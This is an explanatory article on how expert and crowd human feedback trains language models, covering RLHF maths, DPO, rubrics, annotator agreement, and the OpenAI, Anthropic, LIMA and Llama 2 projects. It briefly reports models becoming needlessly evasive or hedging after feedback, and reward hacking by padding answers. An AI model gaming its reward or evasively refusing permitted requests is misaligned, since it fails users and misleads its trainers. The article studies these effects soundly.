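# Expert human feedback as training data for frontier AI models

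## How human judgements become a training signal

In expert human feedback, doctors, lawyers, engineers, scientists and other trained people write, compare and grade AI models' answers, and developers train the models on the results. To build a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a developer first trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. This pre-training gives the model broad knowledge but does not make it reliably answer questions helpfully. The developer then turns the model into an assistant through post-training, the late stage at which most human judgement enters.

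An annotator is anyone who writes, compares or grades answers used to train a model. An expert annotator is one the developer chose for their training or work experience in the relevant field. Developers can also get cheaper judgements from automatic checks, other models acting as graders, and annotators without special training. Whether an expert adds anything to these depends partly on how much of a judgement the training procedure can use, which is often less than one would expect.

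The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps and a team of about 40 contractors. The first step used ideal answers to about 13,000 prompts, the second used rankings of model answers to 33,000 prompts, and the third used 31,000 prompts with no new human labels. This is very little data compared with a pre-training corpus, yet the annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

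### Demonstrations and comparisons

Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, part of a course that goes with his online textbook on RLHF, uses a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. An annotator who writes a demonstration for this prompt supplies the answer the model ought to give: molecules in the air scatter the short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the long ones, an effect known as Rayleigh scattering. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce that text. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, and π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) for the probability that the model gives to token t after everything that precedes it. Training lowers the loss

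L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The sum usually covers only the tokens of the answer, so the model learns to answer prompts and not to write them.

A demonstration carries a lot of information, but a person has to write the ideal answer, which is slow. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, adds that qualities such as tone or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better, so in the second step the model writes the answers and the annotator compares them.

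Suppose the model's second answer to the sky prompt attributes the colour to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff", and the annotator prefers the Rayleigh answer. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not the annotator's reason. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

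A physicist and a bright twelve-year-old would give this pair the same label, so the physicist's extra knowledge would not show up in the data. It would show up only on a harder pair where it changed the physicist's choice, for instance two fluent answers that both mention Rayleigh scattering, one of which gets the dependence on wavelength backwards.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model has to turn many such choices into a score for any answer. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that outputs a single number r. To train it they need a rule that connects scores with choices, and nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). With p = eʳ this becomes

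P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer 1.2 and the vague one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted preference for the Rayleigh answer is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and if the annotator did choose it, the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the annotator clicked the wrong button, the recorded choice has a predicted probability of only 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. At these scores, the wrong label narrows the gap more than twice as strongly as a correct label would widen it.

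Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same predictions and losses as 1.2 and 0.4. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that their annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes that a single scale of quality underlies everyone's choices, which is questionable when competent people disagree. Lambert treats it as a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

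Developers could instead ask for ratings, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each answer. According to Lambert, they commonly train on relative orderings and keep ratings as additional information. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the case for comparisons to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two stimuli apart more reliably than they put a value on one. Ratings also depend on how severe the annotator is, so one person may give a 4 where another gives a 3, but that severity cancels out when the same person compares two answers.

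Many annotation interfaces ask how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five points, or of eight to rule out ties. Developers then often reduce the reply to a binary label, which loses this detail. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some of it by using the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where a larger margin m for strongly preferred answers pushed the model to score them further above the rejected ones. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains. Without it, a doctor who rejects an answer because it would endanger a patient contributes the same binary label as one who rejects an answer for being slightly wordy.

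Annotators can produce more comparisons from each prompt they read by ranking several answers at once. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better accuracy by processing all pairs from one prompt together.

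### Rubrics and grading models

A rubric can record the reasons that a comparison leaves out. For the sky prompt, a physicist might give three points for naming scattering by air molecules, three for saying that shorter wavelengths scatter more, and two for keeping to one sentence, and subtract four for the mistaken claim that the sky reflects the sea. A language model acting as grader checks the answer against each criterion, and the points add up to a reward. The Rayleigh answer earns 8 and the vague one 2. The physicist could also add a point for explaining why the sky is not violet, since violet light scatters even more than blue. Few other annotators would think to include that criterion, and once it is in the rubric, the grader can check every future answer to the prompt against it.

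*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a training method that uses rubrics for tasks that are hard to verify. Tasks that a simple rule or test can check get a verifiable reward, a score computed automatically. For the hard-to-verify tasks, DeepSeek abandoned the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number and needs many human labels. Instead, the model being trained also serves as the grader, working from rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning improves both its grading and its answers. DeepSeek claims better performance from "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The claim is hard to assess because the description of the method doesn't give the number of annotations or the annotators' qualifications.

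How well rubrics capture human preferences depends a lot on how specific their criteria are. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) examined this for long reports that AI systems compile from many sources. General rubrics defined by people predicted which of two reports a person would prefer barely better than chance. Rubrics that a model generated for each query did better, reaching about 65% accuracy when the generator was trained with a reward based on human preferences. The generator still needed those preferences to learn what makes a good rubric.

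Yang and colleagues compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using lawyers as judges. They took 30 tasks from a benchmark compiled by Harvey, a legal AI company, and varied the prompt to have Claude Opus 4.6 write work products at three quality levels. Practising attorneys then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences. Averaged over tasks, the rank correlation with the intended order of quality was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics, and the comparisons took less than half the time.

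Those two figures overstate the reliability of a single judgement. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for rubrics and 50% for guessing. The high correlation came from pooling about 51 comparisons per task. The prompts may also have changed something that readers notice at a glance but Harvey's criteria did not cover, in which case other rubrics might have done better. But legal experts wrote these rubrics and other legal experts reviewed them, and the scores still missed much of what the attorneys could see in a pair of documents.

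### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Whichever way the reward arises, reinforcement learning uses it in the same manner. The policy, as the model in training is now called, writes answers to a stream of prompts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers of the kind that scored well. No annotator reads these answers. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

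Here E[r(x, y)] is the average reward of the policy's answers, π_ref is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the starting model. The divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers the policy writes, and it is zero when the policy and starting model behave identically. The constant β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to give the Rayleigh answer, which has a reward of 1.2, then at β = 0.1 the penalty on that answer is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, which leaves 0.9.

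*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The first problem is more serious for human feedback. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers because annotators tended to pick them, the policy can raise its reward by padding its answers. Raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The penalty limits reward hacking but does not correct the reward model.

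InstructGPT's training used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. It works, but it is expensive, since the policy must keep generating fresh answers throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it. The policy that maximises the objective above is known exactly: it gives each answer the probability π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), up to a constant for the prompt. Solving this for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula because both answers share a prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

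L = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In tests on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better. But it still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumptions, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an explicit reward model can do better when data are scarce or those assumptions fail. Expert comparisons are usually scarce, so DPO's simplicity doesn't necessarily make it the better choice for them.

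### Fresh answers and the recipes of 2026

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons become less useful as the model changes. Annotators can only compare answers that a model has written, and models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes. Once training has removed a mistake, further comparisons that punish it teach the policy little, while the new policy makes errors that no annotator has yet seen. Developers therefore prefer comparisons of answers from the current family of models, which they call "on-policy" data. The penalty keeps the policy near answers that the reward model can score accurately, and new comparisons help the reward model stay accurate as the policy changes.

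Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which they collect comparisons on the best current policy, train a new reward model, and then train a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons used outputs from the supervised fine-tuned models, and only some used outputs from later policies. Lambert says the need for on-policy data, meaning data from the model currently being trained, is not well documented. He infers it partly from the reports on early Claude models and Llama 2, which describe several rounds of RLHF. If he is right, a specialist's demonstrations can also be used to train the next generation of models, but their comparisons become less useful with each new model. A team that has booked specialists for a few weeks would then need to have its current model ready when they start.

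Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how post-training recipes have changed since InstructGPT's three steps. Tülu 3, an open recipe from late 2024, went from supervised fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the central stage. In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and to merge them at the end. DeepSeek-V4 merges more than ten. In the merging step, the final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities, token by token, closer to those of the relevant specialist. This needs no annotators, so human judgement reaches the final model through the specialists, each of which has had its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The pattern is common but not universal,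 and Lambert and Timbers find no mention of it for Kimi K2.5, for example.

The role people still play in training is only partly public. Answers written by strong models now dominate supervised fine-tuning, and Lambert says human data is still needed for new kinds of task, such as those in healthcare and law. Elsewhere he names two other main uses: writing prompts, which determine the topics a model trains on, and constructing tasks at the edge of what models can do. Preference comparisons continue, but nobody outside the companies knows the balance between those made by humans and those made by models, known as AI feedback. As of 2026, no developer of an open model has fully released its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. The visible trend is away from bulk labelling and towards work suited to experts, though with so little disclosed it is hard to say how much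 of this work there is.

### Measuring agreement

If two qualified people label the same answers differently, at least one of the labels says something about the person as well as the answer. Researchers measure this as inter-rater reliability. The obvious measure, the share of items on which two annotators agree, is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Take 100 comparisons in which both annotators choose answer A 70% of the time:

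| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 60 | 10 |
| First annotator chose B | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100. But two people who ignored the answers and simply chose A 70% of the time would both choose A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both choose B in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and so agree on 58% by luck. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

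κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two annotators each split their choices evenly between A and B, 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60. If both chose A 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, so 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which would give a kappa of about 0.45 if their choices were evenly split and there were no ties.

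Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but is calculated from disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with scales on which confusing a 1 with a 5 is worse than confusing a 1 with a 2. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It measures the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between annotators or random error.

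High reliability shows that annotators are responding to the same thing, but that thing may not be quality. Yang and colleagues warn that annotators can converge on surface features that are only loosely related to quality. For example, annotators who always preferred the longer answer would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, whether or not the longer answers were better.

### What makes an annotator an expert

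Some developers and researchers judge expertise by credentials, such as a medical licence or a doctorate. A credential is easy to check before any work begins, but it certifies competence in a field, which is a somewhat different skill from judging a model's answers. Others look at work experience. The attorneys in JudgmentBench qualified as practising lawyers with substantial experience, some of them at major American firms. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers who came through the data company Snorkel AI at $125, which suggests that "legal expert" can cover a wide range of people.

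The alternative is to ignore the biography and measure how often a person is right. Liu and colleagues describe models that add a reliability parameter for each annotator, here λ, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ · (r(A) − r(B)))

The two sky answers have a gap of 0.8, so an annotator with λ = 3 picks the better one 92% of the time, and one with λ = 0.25 picks it only 55% of the time. Estimates of λ let a developer give more weight to reliable annotators and send them the comparisons where their judgement helps most. These tend to be the close ones, because a comparison whose outcome is nearly certain adds little information whoever makes it.

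Using a single λ for each annotator assumes that their reliability is the same across topics, but a cardiologist may be an excellent judge of answers about heart failure and a mediocre judge of answers about tax. Some newer models let λ vary with the type of prompt. A harder problem is that when the scores r come from the pooled choices of all annotators, λ measures how closely a person agrees with the pool. If nine generalists prefer a fluent but mistaken answer and one specialist prefers the correct one, the specialist's estimated reliability will fall. Test questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they are hardest to write in the fields where developers most want expert judgement. Yang and colleagues note that in law, even the outcome of a case is a poor guide to the quality of a brief, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

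## How OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators in 2022

In March and April 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic described how they had trained assistants on human feedback. Most prompts in both projects had no known answer to check annotators against, so each company needed another way to decide whose judgement to trust. OpenAI tested candidates for agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic looked for people who held interesting conversations with its models and largely let them judge the answers as they saw fit. Neither company recruited specialists, so the two projects show what feedback from non-specialists could achieve.

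### OpenAI's screening test

OpenAI had reason to choose annotators carefully. For an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers sent written instructions and about 100 worked examples to Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers then agreed with Scale's annotators only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

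For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found candidates through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Candidates flagged text that might be toxic, sexual, violent or political, and ranked model answers by quality. The researchers compared these judgements with their own. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7. OpenAI wanted a mixed team but could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers chose about 40 people subjectively, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement and a writing score of 6.

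None of these tests measured professional knowledge. Of the 19 annotators who answered an anonymous survey, about half reported an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% reported a master's, and none reported a doctorate. Ouyang and colleagues generally told annotators to skip items they lacked the expertise for. This kept some uninformed guesses out of the data, but it also meant that the prompts where an expert would have helped most were among the most likely to go unlabelled.

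The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with its members. They trained new annotators, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. While labelling the training data, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless an answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. This exception did not apply to high-stakes subjects such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators had to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

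The researchers suspect that one of these instructions, to reward "epistemic humility" (a willingness to admit uncertainty), taught InstructGPT to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Giving every annotator the same instruction makes their labels more consistent, but it also makes any mistakes the instruction causes more consistent.

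The training prompts came partly from the annotators and partly from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website:

| Training stage | Prompts from annotators | Prompts from customers | What annotators added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | An ideal answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

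Annotators wrote most of the early prompts because few customers had been giving GPT-3 direct instructions. Half of the demonstrations for annotator-written prompts were 18 tokens or shorter, and the researchers often built several training examples from one template.

Annotators preferred even the smallest InstructGPT to the much larger untuned GPT-3. They chose the largest InstructGPT over an untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to guide it.

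But the people judging the models had also supplied the training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned that a model can do well in such a test by exploiting quirks of the labelling process. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same vendors, who took no screening test and produced none of the training data. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The reward models correctly predicted the preferences of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups whose data they were trained on.

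The effect of the screening itself is less clear. The screened annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3%, so there is no sign that screening increased agreement. The figures don't show that it reduced agreement either, because the unscreened annotators worked only on evaluations, where the differences between answers may have been easier to see.

### Anthropic's crowd

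*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a more open-ended task. Annotators chatted with a model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, about anything they liked. At each turn they saw two responses and chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness task they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful response.

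Anthropic's researchers thought human feedback would be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. They therefore wanted tasks that felt familiar to annotators, which is nearly the opposite of asking a specialist for a technical judgement.

Anthropic recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It invited US-based workers with the site's "Masters" qualification, which Amazon awards for a good record on the site, not for a university degree. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, judged them mainly on sophistication and variety, and listed the workers they wanted to keep. Recruits from Upwork brought this regular group to around 30. A second group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and did mostly red-teaming.

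The researchers chose people who wrote well and led interesting discussions, conjecturing that they would also be better judges of the model's responses. They banned a few workers who supplied very poor data but did not otherwise filter anyone by the quality of their labels. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return on their money as a smaller dataset with more checking. Most of the work, though, came from fewer people than OpenAI's team of 40.

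The annotators made about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The first 86,000 compared responses from Anthropic's initial model. Another 54,000 compared responses from a system that typically generated 16 and used an early reward model to choose among them. The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, used models already trained with RLHF, which the researchers updated roughly every week. Because Anthropic published its data, these choices influenced work outside the company. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, counts more than 1,000 citations of it and more than 200 models trained on it.

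Bai and colleagues tried to measure label quality, but the usual methods did not suit the task well. A common method is to mix in items that the researchers have labelled themselves and check which annotators label them correctly, but this is hard to do when each annotator is having a different conversation. The researchers then asked workers to review one another's comparisons. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because choosing between two responses became harder as the conversation became more sophisticated. Filtering by agreement could therefore have removed the people who asked the most demanding questions. It could likewise remove an expert who tests a model on the hard cases in their own field.

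When Bai and colleagues later checked their own labels against the workers' on about 320 comparisons, the two groups agreed about 63% of the time, which the researchers call poor compared with OpenAI's work. If both groups chose each option equally often, that is a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26. The 63% figure is rough, since sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points either way. The researchers also suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model scored several points lower on it than on the full test set.

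### What each method assumes

Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers assumes that the model should learn the researchers' judgement. It removes errors where the researchers are right, but it also penalises a candidate who knows more than they do, much as pooled ratings can penalise a lone specialist. Ouyang and colleagues say that the model learned their own preferences and those of their annotators, and they do not claim that either group is the right source. In its post about InstructGPT, OpenAI adds the influence of its customers and of the policies that govern their use of its models.

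Not filtering a varied crowd of annotators keeps judgements that the researchers would not have made, but it also keeps more careless and mistaken ones. It works if the mistakes are mostly independent, so that they cancel out. If each annotator independently picks the better response 63% of the time, a majority of 25 would be right about 91% of the time. Neither company routinely collected many judgements of the same pair of responses, and most of OpenAI's comparisons had a single annotator. Instead, the reward model pools the judgements by learning what annotators tended to prefer across many similar pairs.

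Some evidence suggests that this worked. Anthropic's largest reward model, trained on the crowd workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. It also scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons that the researchers had written to test for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, where another research group had reported a human average of 75%.

Random errors weaken the training signal even when they cancel out. If 75% of annotators prefer the better answer in a pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers a score gap of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If carelessness lowers that share to 63%, the gap shrinks to 0.53. The better answer still scores higher, but halving every gap has the same effect on the policy as doubling the penalty β. A developer can compensate by lowering β, and can collect more comparisons to estimate the smaller gaps accurately.

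Majority voting doesn't correct errors that most annotators share. If only 37% of them recognise the better response, a majority of 25 will be right about 9% of the time, and adding more people of the same kind lowers that figure. Bai and colleagues compare two responses about how American presidential elections work. One is an admission of ignorance, and the other is a fluent explanation with several errors, including the claim that there are 270 electors in all, when there are 538 and 270 are needed to win. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent one. Researchers had written both responses, but the reward model had been trained only on text from models, so unfamiliar text may explain part of the failure.

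Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose good answers, and crowd workers preferred the model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time. In one exchange about the origin of the word "gaol", the model made mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would miss without a reference book. They conclude that annotators stop penalising errors once the errors become subtle enough. A historical linguist would have caught the mistakes about "gaol", and catching errors that other annotators miss is probably the clearest benefit an expert could have brought to either project.

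Some of the crowd workers' other mistakes had little to do with expertise. Anthropic told them to be very suspicious of web links, but they often preferred responses with broken links. Checking a link takes a few seconds and no training, but Mechanical Turk pays by the task, which encourages speed. The workers also rewarded the model for evading harmful requests, according to *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's follow-up paper. The resulting assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. Anthropic might have prevented this by giving the same workers different instructions.

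Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, interprets OpenAI's annotators as extending the designers' judgement and Anthropic's as providing independent evidence, but finds that neither company followed its approach strictly. OpenAI also selected people for their own sense of what different groups find offensive, which its researchers might not share. Anthropic discussed difficult cases with its regular workers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' views into judgements meant to be the workers' own.

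### The missing comparison

OpenAI's 73% agreement rate and Anthropic's 63% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether screening works. OpenAI's figure is for annotators agreeing with one another, while Anthropic's is for researchers agreeing with workers. The tasks also differed, since OpenAI's annotators mostly ranked answers to customers' prompts and Anthropic's chose between responses in conversations they had steered themselves. Two responses from the same model can also be so similar that careful people disagree about them.

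Both methods produced models that annotators clearly preferred to the models the projects started from, so useful training evidently doesn't require annotators who agree closely with the researchers. It remains unknown whether OpenAI would have done better with Anthropic's crowd, or Anthropic with OpenAI's screening test. To find out, someone would have to give both pools the same prompts and answers, spend the same amount on each, train a model on each set of labels, and have a third group judge the results. If the researchers were the judges, the annotators chosen for agreeing with them would have an advantage.

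The projects provide even less evidence about specialists. The closest comes from programming, where Anthropic's workers probably had little expertise and their conversations contained hardly any code. Training on their feedback still made the larger models that Anthropic had already trained on code modestly better at Python problems. Giving such a model a few examples in the prompt instead worked slightly better. General feedback can evidently help a little outside the annotators' competence, perhaps by making models better at following instructions, but nobody tested what feedback from programmers would have added.

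According to the survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the two standard criteria for screening annotators had become, by 2024, agreement with other annotators and with experts. Lambert reports that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, often through vendors that deliver it in weekly batches and use the first weeks to adjust the work to the buyer's aims. Developers have also started using AI models to make some of the comparisons and have begun to recruit specialists for technical subjects.

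## How many annotations LIMA and Llama 2 needed

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many quick judgements or fewer careful ones. The idea that quality beats quantity in human feedback largely goes back to two Meta projects from 2023, LIMA and Llama 2. Both based it on demonstrations, but Meta went on to buy more than a million preference comparisons.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a first-generation LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. They wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to share one style,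 that of a helpful assistant.

The LIMA project tested what the researchers call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, which started from the same base model but was fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. Because Alpaca's data also differed from LIMA's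 in origin and variety, this result alone is weak evidence about the effect of quantity.

Tests on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model separated these factors better. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher, on a scale of 1 to 6, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Stack Exchange's varied questions also gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data as much as 16-fold did not raise the score.

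ChatGPT gave these scores, grading for helpfulness. The filters selected for style as well as quality, since they removed answers that were short, very long or in the first person, so part of the half-point gain may come from style. In the main test the judges were crowd workers, and Anthropic had already found that such annotators stop penalising errors once the errors become subtle. The evaluations were therefore well suited to detecting a change in format, which is what fine-tuning teaches according to the hypothesis, but much less suited to detecting whether more examples, or examples by specialists, would have made the answers more accurate.

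The figure of 1,000 also leaves out a good deal of human judgement. The researchers accepted a Stack Exchange answer only if it had a score of at least 10, meaning at least ten more votes for it than against. The 400 answers therefore had at least 4,000 favourable votes from the sites' users, some of whom presumably knew the subject well. LIMA needed few examples partly because these users had already done the selecting for free.

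A small set also leaves gaps. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation, and in 6 of 10 test conversations LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. Only 13 examples showed how to turn down a harmful request, and LIMA gave safe replies to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. When a user wanted to quiet a neighbour's dog by slipping something into its food, LIMA recommended a sedating antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that the work of writing its training examples is hard to scale up.

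If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a cardiologist's demonstration mainly teaches a model how a cardiologist would organise an answer, and the medical facts have to be in the model already. A developer would then want demonstrations from specialists, but not many of them.

### Llama 2's million comparisons

Two months after LIMA, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar experience with demonstrations. The team started with public datasets, then set aside millions of outside examples in favour of a few thousand better ones commissioned through vendors. Results improved notably, and the team stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. Puxin Xu and Yuning Mao worked on both projects, so this is not a fully independent confirmation.

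The team then compared 180 of the human demonstrations with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's answers were often just as good, so they put more of the annotators' time into comparisons. Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two variants of the model and recorded how much better the chosen answer was. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the fourteenth. The total was 1,418,091, or about 51 comparisons for every demonstration. The reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data when the collection ended.

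Touvron and colleagues give a reason for treating the two kinds of data differently. Even good annotators vary in how well they write, and a model trained by supervised fine-tuning learns from their weak answers as well as their strong ones. The skill of the best writers also limits how good the model's answers can be. Comparisons avoid both problems because people can recognise a good answer they could not have written, much as people who cannot paint can still judge paintings. The analogy is less convincing for expert subjects. To tell which of two drug doses is safe, an annotator needs much of the knowledge needed to write the answer.

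Comparisons lose value as the model changes, so the researchers collected new ones before each round of training. The choices became harder as the model improved, and annotators more often marked the better answer as only negligibly better or said they were unsure. The helpfulness reward model gave the annotators' choice the higher score in 80.7% of the pairs where they had found one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% of the pairs where they had found the difference negligible or were unsure.

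More data may not be the only reason accuracy rose, because later batches also came from newer models, contained harder prompts and involved annotators with more practice. The test set included 1,000 comparisons from every batch, so a reward model trained on more batches had probably also been trained on outputs from more of the model versions in the test set. The experiment varied the amount of data and the size of the reward model but not the accuracy of the annotators, so it doesn't show whether fewer but more accurate comparisons would have worked as well.

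### What a wrong label costs

A short calculation shows how much accuracy could be worth. Take two answers so close in quality that 60% of perfectly careful annotators would choose A and 40% would choose B. Now suppose that slips reverse a share ε of the labels at random. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

0.6 × (1 − ε) + 0.4 × ε = 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 2ε)

Without errors, A is 10 percentage points above an even split. Random errors at a rate of ε multiply that margin by 1 − 2ε, so it falls to 9 points at a 5% error rate and 4 points at 30%.

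The labels also contain sampling error. With n labels, the observed share typically misses the true one by about 0.5/√n, which is nearly the same in both cases. A 4-point lead therefore stands out as clearly as a 9-point lead only if the developer has (9/4)², or about 5.06, times as many labels. In general, the number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)²:

| Error rate ε | Signal left, 1 − 2ε | Labels that match 10,000 at 5% error |
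|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 12,700 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 22,500 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 50,600 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 202,500 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 810,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

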